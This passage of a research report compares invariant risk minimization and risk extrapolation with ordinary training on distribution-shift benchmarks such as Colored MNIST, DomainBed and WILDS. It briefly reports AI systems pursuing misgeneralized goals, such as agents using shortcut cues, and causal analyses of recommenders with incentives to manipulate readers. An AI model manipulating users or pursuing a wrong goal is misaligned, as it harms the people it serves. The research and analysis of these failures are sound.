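The invariant features $z_c$ have the same $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ in every environment, while the environmental features have a $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ that depend on the environment. The classifier receives a mixture of the invariant and environmental features, from which it could in principle recover each one. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from every training environment, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

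If the mixture is linear, IRM's success depends on whether the number of training environments $E$ exceeds the number of environmental features $d_e$. If $E > d_e$, then under mild conditions every non-trivial solution that satisfies IRM's constraint ignores the environmental features, and the best one generalizes to all environments. This threshold is lower than the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem. But if $E \le d_e$ and the environmental averages are linearly independent, the optimal solution uses environmental features. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more environmental features than environments.

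For example, suppose a photograph has two background cues, greenness and the presence of fences, measured as scores with variance 1. For cows, greenness averages 2 and fences average 1 in one country, while greenness averages 1 and fences average 2 in the other. For camels, the averages are the negatives of these. Neither cue is stable by itself, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries. The same classifier based on the sum is therefore optimal in both and satisfies IRM's constraint.

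Suppose the animal's shape is an invariant feature with an average of 1 and a variance of 1, which alone gives 84% accuracy. A predictor that combines shape with the sum of the background cues is right 99% of the time in both training countries, so IRM selects it. In a country where both background cues average −1 for cows and 1 for camels, that predictor is right only 20% of the time. A third training country in which both cues averaged 1 for cows would have shown that the sum is unstable. With hundreds of background cues, the developer would need hundreds of training countries.

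Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, with too few environments, some predictors satisfy IRM's constraint while using only environmental features. Such a predictor makes fewer errors than the best invariant one in every environment where those features are informative enough. In the example, the sum alone gives 98% accuracy, compared with 84% for shape.

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but is not. They draw balls around the average environmental features of each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its data. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls and all features, as ERM would, outside them. The share of training data outside the balls shrinks exponentially with $d_e$. With 1,000 environmental features and one reasonable choice of radius, it is less than one example in thirty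 trillion, so the penalty in IRMv1 is almost zero. In an environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every input falls outside the balls, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on more than 97% of inputs, apart from a small correction.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that nonlinear IRM generalizes only if the training environments roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM would do about as well. They extend their results to several related objectives, including risk extrapolation. But the nonlinear theorem shows only that a bad solution exists and scores well on the objective, not that gradient descent would find it. To reach that solution, a network would have to learn a sharp change of behaviour in a region where it has almost no data. Kamath and colleagues add that the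 construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorize them.

The linear result is harder to dismiss because the bad predictor is simple and has a lower training error. It does not undermine invariant causal prediction, because that method uses observed variables rather than hidden features. Rosenfeld and colleagues still describe that method as promising.

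### False solutions in the practical version

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that adding environments does not fix. They reduced each Colored MNIST image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. The label is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape bit disagrees with the label at a fixed rate $\alpha$, and the colour bit disagrees with it at a rate $\beta$ that depends on the environment. With the original rates, $\alpha = 0.25$ in both environments and $\beta = 0.1$ in one and 0.2 in the other, exact IRM learns to ignore colour. So does the version with a linear classifier, which IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ grows.

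They then changed the rates to $\alpha = 0.1$ in both environments and $\beta = 0.2$ in one and 0.25 in the other, which makes shape the more reliable cue. The table shows the loss (half the squared error) in these two environments and in one where the colours are reversed.

| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | Linear IRM | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $\beta = 0.2$ | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
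| Training, $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Test, $\beta = 0.9$ | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

Exact IRM behaves as intended and has the same loss in every environment. Linear IRM relies more on colour than ERM does and has a higher loss when the colours reverse.

The cause is that the penalty only checks whether rescaling the output would help. Let $a$ be the output when shape and colour both indicate 1, and $b$ the output when shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, and suppose that reversing both cues reverses the sign of the output. The penalty is zero if

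$$a^2(0.9 - 0.8\beta) + b^2(0.1 + 0.8\beta) = a(0.9 - \beta) + b(\beta - 0.1)$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so a predictor that satisfies the equation in two environments satisfies it in all of them. One type of solution has $a = b$, with both equal to 0 or both equal to 0.8, and ignores colour. The other has $a + b = 1.25$, with one value equal to 0.96 and the other to 0.29. The predictor with $a = 0.96$ and $b = 0.29$ depends heavily on colour, yet it satisfies the equation in every environment and has a lower training loss than the predictor that ignores colour. Adding more environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 does not change which predictor is chosen.

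Solving the same equation for other values of $\alpha$ shows that these false solutions exist only if shape predicts the wrong label less than about 15% of the time. The rate in the original Colored MNIST is 25%, so the benchmark happened to avoid this problem.

The failure was milder in actual networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained them with the new rates, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, and a network selected by its training objective did about as poorly as always answering zero. IRMv1 did worse relative to ERM with an architecture that processed colour and shape separately.

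Exact IRM fares better in their analysis. In the two-bit problem, it identifies the right predictor from any two different environments. They prove a similar result for almost any choice of two or more environments if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities vary analytically (a strong form of smoothness) from one environment to another. Even so, exact IRM can choose badly when several predictors are invariant, since the one with the lowest error in training may not have the lowest error elsewhere. In their example the difference is small, with a loss of at most 0.50 instead of 0.47.

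Finite data causes a more serious problem. Sampling noise makes every correlation differ slightly between environments, so probably no useful predictor satisfies the exact constraint. When Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates of three environments by at most 0.005 to imitate this noise, linear IRM learned to output zero for every input. IRMv1 can tolerate small differences if $\lambda$ is moderate, but Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

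These results appeared in 2020 and 2021, so they cannot explain why safety researchers chose detectors and corruption benchmarks before then. They did give anyone considering IRM at the end of the period good reason to hesitate.

### A recent defence of causal methods

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues that no system can generalize reliably under distribution shift without causal structure, and that larger models and more data will not remove this requirement. He divides features into causal and spurious ones. His central theorem states that a predictor that uses spurious features fails in some environment, that causal features suffice for the best possible worst-case error, and that ERM on a single environment will use any spurious correlation it finds there.

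Rosenfeld, Kamath and their colleagues could accept most of this. Their best invariant predictors also use only stable features and do well after the shift. They dispute whether IRM can find those features. Fokoué's theorem assumes that the division into causal and spurious features exists and doesn't show how to learn it from pixels.

Fokoué addresses learning in a separate proposition, that IRM recovers the causal features if the environments are sufficiently diverse. This condition assumes away the difficulty that Rosenfeld and colleagues identified, since in their linear model sufficient diversity means more environments than environmental features. He also recommends IRMv1 for practical use without discussing the false solutions that Kamath and colleagues found in it, and he cites neither their paper nor the one by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

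His experiments do not test IRM either, but show the value of knowing the right features in advance. In one simulation, an ERM predictor's error rises about 18-fold when a spurious correlation reverses, while a causally adjusted predictor's error rises by only 6%. But the adjusted predictor receives the variable that created the spurious correlation as an extra input. In a simulation modelled on Colored MNIST, ERM's accuracy falls to 14%, while a causal predictor stays near 85% because Fokoué gives it only the shape.

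Fokoué is more persuasive about where invariance might be useful. He describes a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from several hospitals, where sharper images come from sicker patients in one hospital but not in another. The hospitals provide natural environment labels, and the annotation argument may not apply if the diagnosis comes from a laboratory test. But he presents no data for this case, and a handful of hospitals could be too few if scanners, patients and procedures all differ. He lists as open problems how many environments IRM needs and how to define environments when the training data are text for a language model.

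## Risk extrapolation and the safety researchers who pursued invariance

At least one safety researcher took up invariance soon after IRM appeared. David Krueger, who is acknowledged in *Concrete Problems*, co-wrote two research agendas on the safety of advanced AI and led the project that produced risk extrapolation (REx), an alternative to IRM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero et al., 2020) presents REx as a contribution to machine learning in general and makes no argument about AI safety. This report still counts it as safety research because Krueger also co-wrote safety agendas. It is the main counterexample to the claim that safety researchers neglected invariance.

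### Extrapolating from differences in error

REx assumes that new environments will differ in the same ways as the training environments, but possibly by more. If a model makes more errors in one training environment than in another, its error rate could rise further in a more extreme one. REx therefore gives up some training accuracy to make error rates more equal across environments.

Let $R_e(\theta)$ be the average error, or risk, of a model with parameters $\theta$ in environment $e$, and let $m$ be the number of training environments. The minimax form of REx trains the model to minimize

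$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1 \\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_{e} \lambda_e R_e(\theta) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min}) \max_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda_{\min} \sum_{e} R_e(\theta)$$

If $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0, this is the error in the worst training environment, which an older method, group distributionally robust optimization, also minimizes. REx allows $\lambda_{\min}$ to be negative. The weight on the worst environment then exceeds 1 and the errors in the others have negative weights, so a gap between environments raises the total.

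The other form adds a penalty on the variance of the errors:

$$\sum_{e} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta))$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ERM, and a very large $\beta$ forces the errors to be equal. Krueger and colleagues found the variance form simpler, more stable and more effective.

Colored MNIST shows why seeking equal errors across environments favours stable features. In its two training environments, colour predicts the wrong label 20% and 10% of the time, while shape does so 25% of the time in both. The table compares a classifier that uses only colour with one that uses only shape. Each method selects the classifier with the lower value.

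| Objective | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| ERM (sum of errors) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Worst training environment ($\lambda_{\min} = 0$) | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Minimax REx ($\lambda_{\min} = -1$) | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Variance REx ($\beta = 200$) | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With $\lambda_{\min} = -1$, the weights are 2 and −1, and the colour classifier's extrapolated error is $2 \times 0.20 - 0.10 = 0.30$, the error it would make in an environment where colour predicted the wrong label 30% of the time. Weights of 8 and −7 give 0.90, its error in the actual test environment. Weights of 10 and −9 extrapolate too far, because they would describe an environment where colour predicted the wrong label 110% of the time. Krueger and colleagues accept that some of their extrapolated environments contain such impossible probabilities.

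A classifier that guessed at random would also have equal errors, 50% in each environment. REx avoids that classifier because random guessing has a higher total error than the shape classifier.

### When equal errors identify causes

Krueger and colleagues prove that exactly equal errors across environments can be enough to identify the causes of a target. In the linear case, the proof requires three environments for each input variable, with an experimenter fixing that variable at a different value in each. If the model gives some variable the wrong weight, its squared error after the intervention is a quadratic function of the chosen value. That function can match the error on undisturbed data for at most two values, so the errors must differ for at least one of the three. Invariant causal prediction compares the whole distribution of errors, whereas REx compares only their averages.

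The result is hard to apply to images. For the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit, the theorem would require 2,352 environments, each with one pixel fixed. The proofs also require the target to be equally hard to predict from its causes in every environment. A more general theorem covers nonlinear models but requires equal errors under each of the infinitely many possible interventions on the inputs.

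The two-variable example that Arjovsky and colleagues used to explain IRM violates the assumption of equal difficulty, because the target is noisier in one environment ($\sigma^2 = 20$) than in the other ($\sigma^2 = 10$). A predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, which combines the cause $X_1$ and the effect $X_2$, has a mean squared error of

$$\sigma^2\big[(a + b - 1)^2 + (b - 1)^2\big] + b^2$$

The errors in the two environments are equal only if the bracket is zero, which requires $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. Strict REx therefore selects a predictor that uses only the effect and ignores the cause. The causal predictor, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, has errors of 10 and 20, so REx rejects it as unstable. IRM handles this case correctly because it does not require the errors to be equal.

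Krueger and colleagues found this weakness themselves. In simulated tasks of this type, they measured how far each method's weights were from the true ones. Both methods came close to the true weights when the noise in the effects varied. In one task where the noise in the target varied, the average squared error of the weights on the non-causal inputs was 19.2 for REx and 0.10 for IRM. The same problem could arise if a disease is harder to diagnose in one hospital's patients than in another's, because REx would treat the difference in difficulty as a sign of a spurious cue.

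### Experiments with two kinds of shift at once

On the original Colored MNIST test, the variance form of REx reached 68.7% accuracy and the minimax form 66.1%, about the same as IRM's 66.9%. Training for the worst environment reached only 22.3%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that all these results depended on settings chosen using the test environment.

REx had a clearer advantage over IRM when a spurious correlation and covariate shift occurred together. Under covariate shift alone, a model can use the whole input without violating IRM's constraint, so IRM offers no benefit over ERM. REx still responds to the higher error in one environment, and can make a model of limited capacity improve on inputs that are rare in the pooled data.

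To test this, Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST in which the link between colour and label still differed between environments. Each variant also changed how often the two classes, particular digits, or two versions of a colour appeared. The variance form of REx beat IRM in all three. With strong imbalances, IRM did no better than guessing in any of 340 random choices of settings, while REx did better than guessing in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of them in the three variants. These figures support REx over IRM, but both methods failed with most settings.

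The timing of the penalty was one reason. If an engineer applies it before the network has learned anything useful, the network tends to give the same answer for every input. If the engineer waits too long, the network memorizes the training examples and its errors fall towards zero in every environment, leaving little difference to penalize. On Colored MNIST the best time was after about 100 passes through the data. Krueger and colleagues suggested raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit, which an engineer can observe without test data, but they had checked this rule only on the task that inspired it.

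They also tested REx on simulated robots, which are closer to the systems that worried safety researchers. The agent received a noisy description of the robot's state, along with clean copies of one or two of the numbers in it. They multiplied the copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by 3 in the test. The copies were more informative than the noisy numbers, but their relation to the reward changed with the multiplier. REx outperformed IRM and ERM on two tasks, averaged over ten runs, with settings tuned on a third.

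The gains mostly disappeared on less artificial data. One experiment used 37 financial indicators to predict whether a company's value would rise in the following year, and treated each year from 2014 to 2018 as an environment. Average accuracy was 54.6% for ERM, 55.3% for IRM and 55.5% for REx, differences well within the margin of error. The three methods also performed about equally well on four standard domain-generalization datasets.

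### Krueger's case for invariance as alignment research

Krueger's doctoral thesis at the Université de Montréal, *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2021), supplies the safety argument missing from the paper. He uses "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to do what its user wants. Good results on ordinary test data don't show that a system does this, because many different rules can fit the data equally well. Users often care which rule the system has learned, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations helps to reveal this.

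Krueger relates the point to the cow on the beach. A system might have the concept of a cat but use the word "cat" to mean only a cat in a familiar pose and place, or even the objects usually found near one. He says it is unclear whether the image tagger fails with cows because of a similar confusion or because it never acquired the right concept.

He also argues against relying on a large and varied dataset alone. If nearly all the data come from environments where colour predicts better than shape, ERM will use colour, and a few counterexamples won't change this. The argument is sound for a fixed mixture of environments in which the stable features cannot predict the label perfectly. It is weaker if the dataset contains enough examples that break the correlation, or if shape alone is enough to predict the label, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' annotation argument.

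Krueger nevertheless doubted the method he had helped develop. About two years after IRM, he wrote that there had been "limited success" in using invariant prediction to solve the robustness problems of deep networks. The only notable success he knew of was a method that calibrates a model's confidence separately in each environment. He thought other ways of biasing networks towards good solutions might matter as much or more. This is direct evidence that poor results discouraged a safety researcher who had tried invariance, though only by 2021 and only in one case.

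He found OOD detection appealing for alignment because users are often satisfied with a system that avoids catastrophic mistakes. He also argued from information theory that reporting whether a system is competent to make a decision takes one bit, while specifying the right decision may take many more. For example, marking a whole region of unusual inputs as unsafe may be simple even though each part of the region calls for a different action. But he warned that detection may have to be impossibly reliable if a single missed error could be fatal. Of the thesis's four papers, one concerns invariance and two concern methods for estimating a network's uncertainty, which could support detection.

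In his thesis, Krueger credits Dan Hendrycks with a large role in starting deep learning research on non-adversarial robustness, and suggests that starting such a field months or years earlier can be valuable even if it would have emerged anyway. He adds that the choice of benchmarks can determine how useful the field is for safety. REx came with no comparable benchmark, and its clearest successes were on slightly modified versions of an existing toy problem.

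Krueger and colleagues knew the benchmark builders' work well. They cite the papers on the maximum-softmax baseline, outlier exposure, ImageNet-C and AugMix, and describe OOD detection as complementary to their goal. REx influenced the study of generalization more than it influenced safety researchers' choice of methods. In generalization research, Rosenfeld and colleagues and Ming and colleagues examined it alongside IRM.

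### Causal models of incentives

A more organized group of safety researchers used causality for another purpose, to analyze agents' incentives. Their main tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph of an agent's decisions, its objective and other relevant variables, with arrows showing what influences what. In the diagram for a system that recommends articles and is rewarded for clicks, one arrow leads from the recommendation to the reader's opinions and another from those opinions to later clicks. This path shows that the system could increase its reward by changing the reader's opinions, so it may have an incentive to manipulate the reader.

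An analyst can draw this graph without training a model or collecting data from several environments. It helps show what behavior an objective encourages, while an invariance method looks for features that will keep predicting a label. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other, because a recommender could rely only on stable features and still be rewarded for manipulating readers, and a wildlife classifier whose objective encourages nothing harmful could still mistake grass for a cow.

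Causal work on incentives began within the period. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) recalls discussing Pearl's causal models with Tom Everitt in 2019. Among other topics, Carey studies when an observation is "material", meaning that an agent can achieve a better result by using it. A working group on causal incentives also formed, with members at Oxford and DeepMind. In an online comment, Reber describes the group's work as "directly on AI safety" and recommends one of its papers as accessible to readers with little training in causality. Because this research concerned incentives, counting all causal research in AI safety as support for invariance would exaggerate that support.

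Krueger also worked on incentives. A study he summarizes in his thesis uses simple test environments to find out when a learning system begins to influence the people whose behaviour it predicts. Some algorithms did so even though their designers had set them to ignore future rewards. Here the system itself causes the distribution shift, and comparing environments collected beforehand would not reveal its incentive to do so.

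### Proposals after 2021

Most of the safety writing that recommends causal methods for generalization came after 2021. One motive was goal misgeneralization, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines as a failure in which an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. Krueger co-authored the paper. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the wall fits this definition.

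A similar shortcut appears in the video game Pong. The computer opponent moves up and down with the ball, so its position almost perfectly predicts the ball's height. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes agents that learned to locate the ball from the opponent's position. Their performance dropped when experimenters hid the opponent or stopped it while the ball was moving towards the agent, although either change makes the game simpler for a human.

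An entrant in a contest on goal misgeneralization proposed applying causal representation learning to human preferences. These methods try to recover high-level variables and their causal relations from raw data such as pixels. An agent could ask for demonstrations in situations designed to separate two correlated features, such as a coin and the wall beside it. The entrant planned to start with small grid worlds and keep deep learning for the rest of the system.

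The proposal acknowledges that the methods could not yet match standard deep learning on ordinary data and cannot separate perfectly correlated features, although a few examples from a new environment might then make this possible. It also notes that a system might represent human preferences correctly and still fail to act on them. In the discussion that followed, a critic objected that causal representation learning was too vague a label for a collection of largely unrelated problems, and that machine learning researchers were reinventing classical causal inference, often badly. Another objection was that no statistical tool can predict something without any data on it. The author conceded this and said he had meant transportability, the study of when results from one environment carry over to another that shares known parts of its causal structure.

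That answer narrows the proposal considerably. Someone still has to know, or learn from several environments, which parts are shared. A reader of another series of posts on causality and agents made a related objection that somebody must first decide how to divide the world into variables, and an AI system might divide it differently from a person. One reply was that the variables must be measurements that all observers agree on. This is reasonable for a diagram of a few variables, but it doesn't explain how a network should find such variables in a photograph.

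Supporters of causal methods still described them as neglected several years later. *Theories of Impact for Causality in AI Safety* (2025) calls the case for causality research "under-stated" in the safety community and lists twelve ways it could help. Three directly concern changes of environment: explaining robustness, predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar conditions, and identifying when a proxy for human values will stop tracking them. The others include interpretability, the design of experiments and the beliefs of AI systems. One reader agreed with the post and recommended invariant causal prediction for thinking about generalization. But the reader doubted that engineers had learned its basic lesson, that any guarantee needs assumptions about how the training and test environments are related.

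## DomainBed, WILDS and direct comparisons

By early 2020, the experimental case for IRM and REx rested mostly on Colored MNIST and simulated data. In July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's four authors, published a much broader test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared nine training methods on seven image datasets and found that none clearly beat ERM. Five months later, the WILDS benchmark extended the comparison to data from hospitals, satellites and wildlife cameras, where IRM did even worse.

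### How DomainBed works

More than thirty methods for domain generalization had appeared by 2020. Researchers had tested them with different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters, so readers could not tell whether a method was better or only better tuned. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz wrote DomainBed, software that compares methods under the same conditions.

DomainBed's datasets include Colored MNIST and a version of MNIST with rotated digits, as well as the camera-trap photographs of Beery and colleagues. It also includes PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which mix photographs with drawings and other styles, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. Only one of the nine methods in the first release, IRM, is designed to find causal invariance. Four others match the distribution of features across domains, including CORAL, which matches the features' means and covariances.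 The rest are ERM, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a method that blends images from different domains, and one that trains a model to generalize from some training domains to others. The first release did not include REx.

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain, trained on the rest and tested on the hidden one, then repeated this for every domain. They tried 20 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer fixes before training, such as the weight of IRM's penalty. They then picked one combination by each of three rules:

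- Training-domain validation picks the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best, on average, on the domain left out.
- Test-domain validation picks the network that does best on images from the hidden domain, which a developer could not do in practice.

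They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy of five of the methods over the seven datasets, from the July 2020 version of the paper.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave one domain out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
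| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD (feature matching) | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the model-selection rules. With training-domain validation, most of IRM's deficit came from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On the camera-trap photographs, which were the closest of the seven datasets to the example of the cow on the beach, IRM scored 47.9% and ERM scored 47.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

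### Choosing settings without the test domain

Results on Colored MNIST depended heavily on the selection rule. With training-domain validation, ERM scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. With test-domain validation, ERM scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%.

Each of these figures is an average over three hidden environments, only one of which reverses the link between colour and label. When that environment is hidden, colour is right 85% of the time in the pooled training data, so ERM learns to use colour and is right about 10% of the time in the test. When either of the others is hidden, the training data includes the reversed environment, so colour is right in only 45% or 50% of the pooled examples, and ERM does best by using shape, which is right 75% of the time. The expected average is (75 + 75 + 10)/3, or 53%, close to the measured 52%. A network that always used shape would average 75%.

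IRM could find such a network, but training-domain validation would not select it. Suppose the engineer trains two networks, and the one trained with a weak penalty uses colour while the one trained with a strong penalty uses shape. On held-out images from the two ordinary environments, the colour network scores 85% and the shape network 75%. The engineer therefore keeps the colour network, which fails when the colours reverse.

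Leaving one domain out does not help in this case. With only two training environments, each trial trains on just one, so there is no second environment for IRM to use. Colour also predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time in the environment left out, so a network that uses colour still scores better there than one that ignores it.

Choosing hyperparameters by accuracy on the training environments favors models that use the unstable cue IRM tries to remove. A selection rule suited to IRM would have to measure something else, such as how little the best classifier varies between environments, and would then rest on the same assumption as IRM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a strategy for choosing its hyperparameters "remains incomplete". They do not consider validation on the test domain a valid benchmark, and when they used it, they limited it to 20 checks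 per method, with no early stopping.

Even with test-domain validation, IRM beat ERM only on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, it averaged about 69% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for ERM.

### What DomainBed left open

On every dataset except the two MNIST ones, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started each method from a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it with random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional conversion to grayscale. With training-domain validation, ERM beat the best published average accuracy on four of the datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. They suspect that the larger network, the augmentation and careful tuning explain most of this improvement, and add that the same changes might also improve some rival methods.

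DomainBed therefore tested whether an invariance method adds anything to pretraining and augmentation, the tools that safety researchers already favoured. IRM did not improve on ERM on PACS, where both methods scored about 85% and IRM was 1.3 points behind. Ilse and colleagues had earlier found IRM 3.6 points ahead on the same dataset, at accuracies of about 70%.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also doubted that the datasets were very informative. It is unclear why a network trained only on photographs should recognize cartoons, and anyone who needed to classify cartoons would probably collect and label a few. Nobody knew the highest accuracy achievable on the hidden domains, so ERM might have been close to that limit or far below it. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving data from different cities as more realistic tests.

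Colored MNIST was also the only one of the seven datasets in which the domain changed the relation between image and label. In the others, the domain changes how the images look, but a dog is labeled a dog in every style. By Arjovsky and colleagues' own argument about human annotators, ERM has a good chance of succeeding in such cases. DomainBed is therefore good evidence about classifying drawings and photographs, but weaker evidence about medical images whose label is a diagnosis that depends on a biopsy.

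Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that every method assumes some relation between training and test data that nobody can check beforehand. ERM assumes the two distributions are the same, and each alternative assumes a different kind of invariance. Amodei and colleagues had made the same complaint in 2016 about covariate shift.

### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists to assemble *WILDS*, a more realistic benchmark of ten datasets in which models trained in the ordinary way perform much worse after a shift that occurs in practice. Beery, who led the camera-trap study, was a co-author.

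Every WILDS dataset has the environment labels that ImageNet lacked, which record the camera, hospital, country or other source of each example. For tasks that required generalizing to new domains, Koh and colleagues chose hyperparameters with a validation set from domains that appeared in neither the training set nor the test set. For the wildlife dataset, they trained on some cameras, tuned on others and tested on a third group. This is fairer to IRM than validation on the training domains, and a developer could do the same.

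The table gives results from the 2021 conference version. The measures vary by row, but higher is always better. The animal task uses macro F1, which accounts for both missed animals and false identifications and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. "Familiar" scores measure performance without the shift or, when the shifted score is for the worst-served groups, average performance.

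| Task | Environments | ERM, familiar | ERM, shifted | IRM, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 15.1 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospitals | 93.2 | 70.3 | 64.2 |
| Genetic changes in cell images | Laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 8.2 |
| Properties of molecules | Molecular scaffolds | 34.4 | 27.2 | 15.6 |
| Toxic online comments | Groups mentioned | 92.2 | 56.0 | 66.3 |
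| Land use from satellites | Years and regions | 48.6 | 32.3 | 30.0 |
| Wealth from satellites | Countries, urban or rural | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | Reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Code completion | Code repositories | 75.4 | 67.9 | 64.3 |

IRM has no straightforward version for the tenth task, finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields. It did worse than ERM on eight of the other nine tasks. The gaps for tumours and wealth are within the variation between runs, but those for animals, cells and molecules are far larger.

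IRM succeeded only on toxic comments, and Koh and colleagues attribute that gain to their implementation's extra sampling of minority groups rather than to IRM itself. Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest error, did better, scoring 70.0%.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' theory had suggested that IRM fails when it has too few environments. WILDS has 323 cameras and 120,084 molecular scaffolds (the core structures by which chemists group molecules), yet IRM lost badly on both tasks. One reason may be that dividing the data into many environments leaves few examples in each. The molecular data contain fewer than four molecules per scaffold, so a method that compares scaffolds would mostly be comparing noise. The hospital data have the opposite problem, with about 90,000 images per hospital but only five hospitals.

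Koh and colleagues remained optimistic about domain labels, because researchers had designed most existing methods for other problems and future methods might make better use of so many domains.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (March 2021) compared domain generalization methods with ERM on clinical data, adding artificial spurious correlations and reversing them in the test. The methods clearly beat ERM only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, they fell well short of a model trained on data without the correlation.

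### Which choices could have rested on this evidence

These comparisons came too late to explain why researchers chose most of the safety projects described so far. The maximum-softmax baseline, outlier exposure, ImageNet-C and AugMix all appeared between 2016 and 2019, before anyone had compared IRM with ERM on a broad set of realistic images.

The situation changed in the second half of 2020. By the start of 2021, a safety researcher planning new work could have read DomainBed, WILDS and the critique by Rosenfeld and colleagues. Krueger's verdict of "limited success" in his 2021 thesis came after all three. Researchers with no interest in theory could also have concluded from DomainBed that the standard techniques for raising ordinary accuracy work well on unfamiliar domains too. That gave them a reason to use larger networks and more augmentation, which many of them were already doing.

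### Matching the method to the shift

Studies published after 2021 help to judge whether the earlier choices were sound, although they cannot explain why researchers made them. IRM may have performed poorly because its single constraint suits only some shifts. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) proves that no fixed constraint of this kind is right for every shift.

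The right constraint depends on how the irrelevant property became linked to the label. If a digit's label determines its colour, the network's features should be independent of colour among images with the same label, but they may correlate with colour overall. If a third factor influences both label and colour, the features should be independent of colour overall, and requiring independence within each label would be a mistake. The right constraint changes again if the domain also influences the features that determine the label, as when one of two hospitals has more female patients.

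Kaur and colleagues developed CACM, a method that applies the constraint matching the kind of link the developer specifies. They tested it on digits whose colour was linked to the label, whose angle varied independently of it, or both.

| Method | Colour shifts | Angle shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

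IRM did no better than guessing when colour shifted, and worse than guessing when both properties shifted. CACM's advantage depends on someone recording the colour of each training image and, in general, saying why colour is correlated with the label. A developer who knows that colour is the problem could instead recolour the images at random. CACM is more useful for properties that people can record but not easily edit, such as the hospital where a scan was made.

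### Causal features in tables of data

With images, a failure of IRM could mean either that causal features don't help or that the network never found them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, separated these possibilities by using tables with named columns, so they could choose the causal features themselves with the help of published research.

Their 16 tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. One task was to predict diabetes in people of a different race from those in the training data. For this task, they classed sex, education and former smoking as causes. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal", because a diagnosis can also change how people eat, and high blood pressure as a likely effect of diabetes. For the main results, they trained about 42,000 models on only the causes, on the causes and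 arguable causes together, or on every column.

Models that used every column had the highest accuracy in new domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. On seven of the tasks, models restricted to clear causes of the target did little more than predict the most common answer. Adding columns that were likely effects of the target to the causal columns improved accuracy in new domains on all five tasks that had them.

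Nastl and Hardt also tried IRM and REx on the eight tasks with enough training domains. Neither beat a standard model trained on the causes and arguable causes. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks.

They do not dispute the theory that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error when other variables can change by any amount, but the changes in their data were apparently too mild for this protection to help. They conclude that supporters of causal methods must now produce real datasets on which the methods succeed, and they name two candidates from hospital care.

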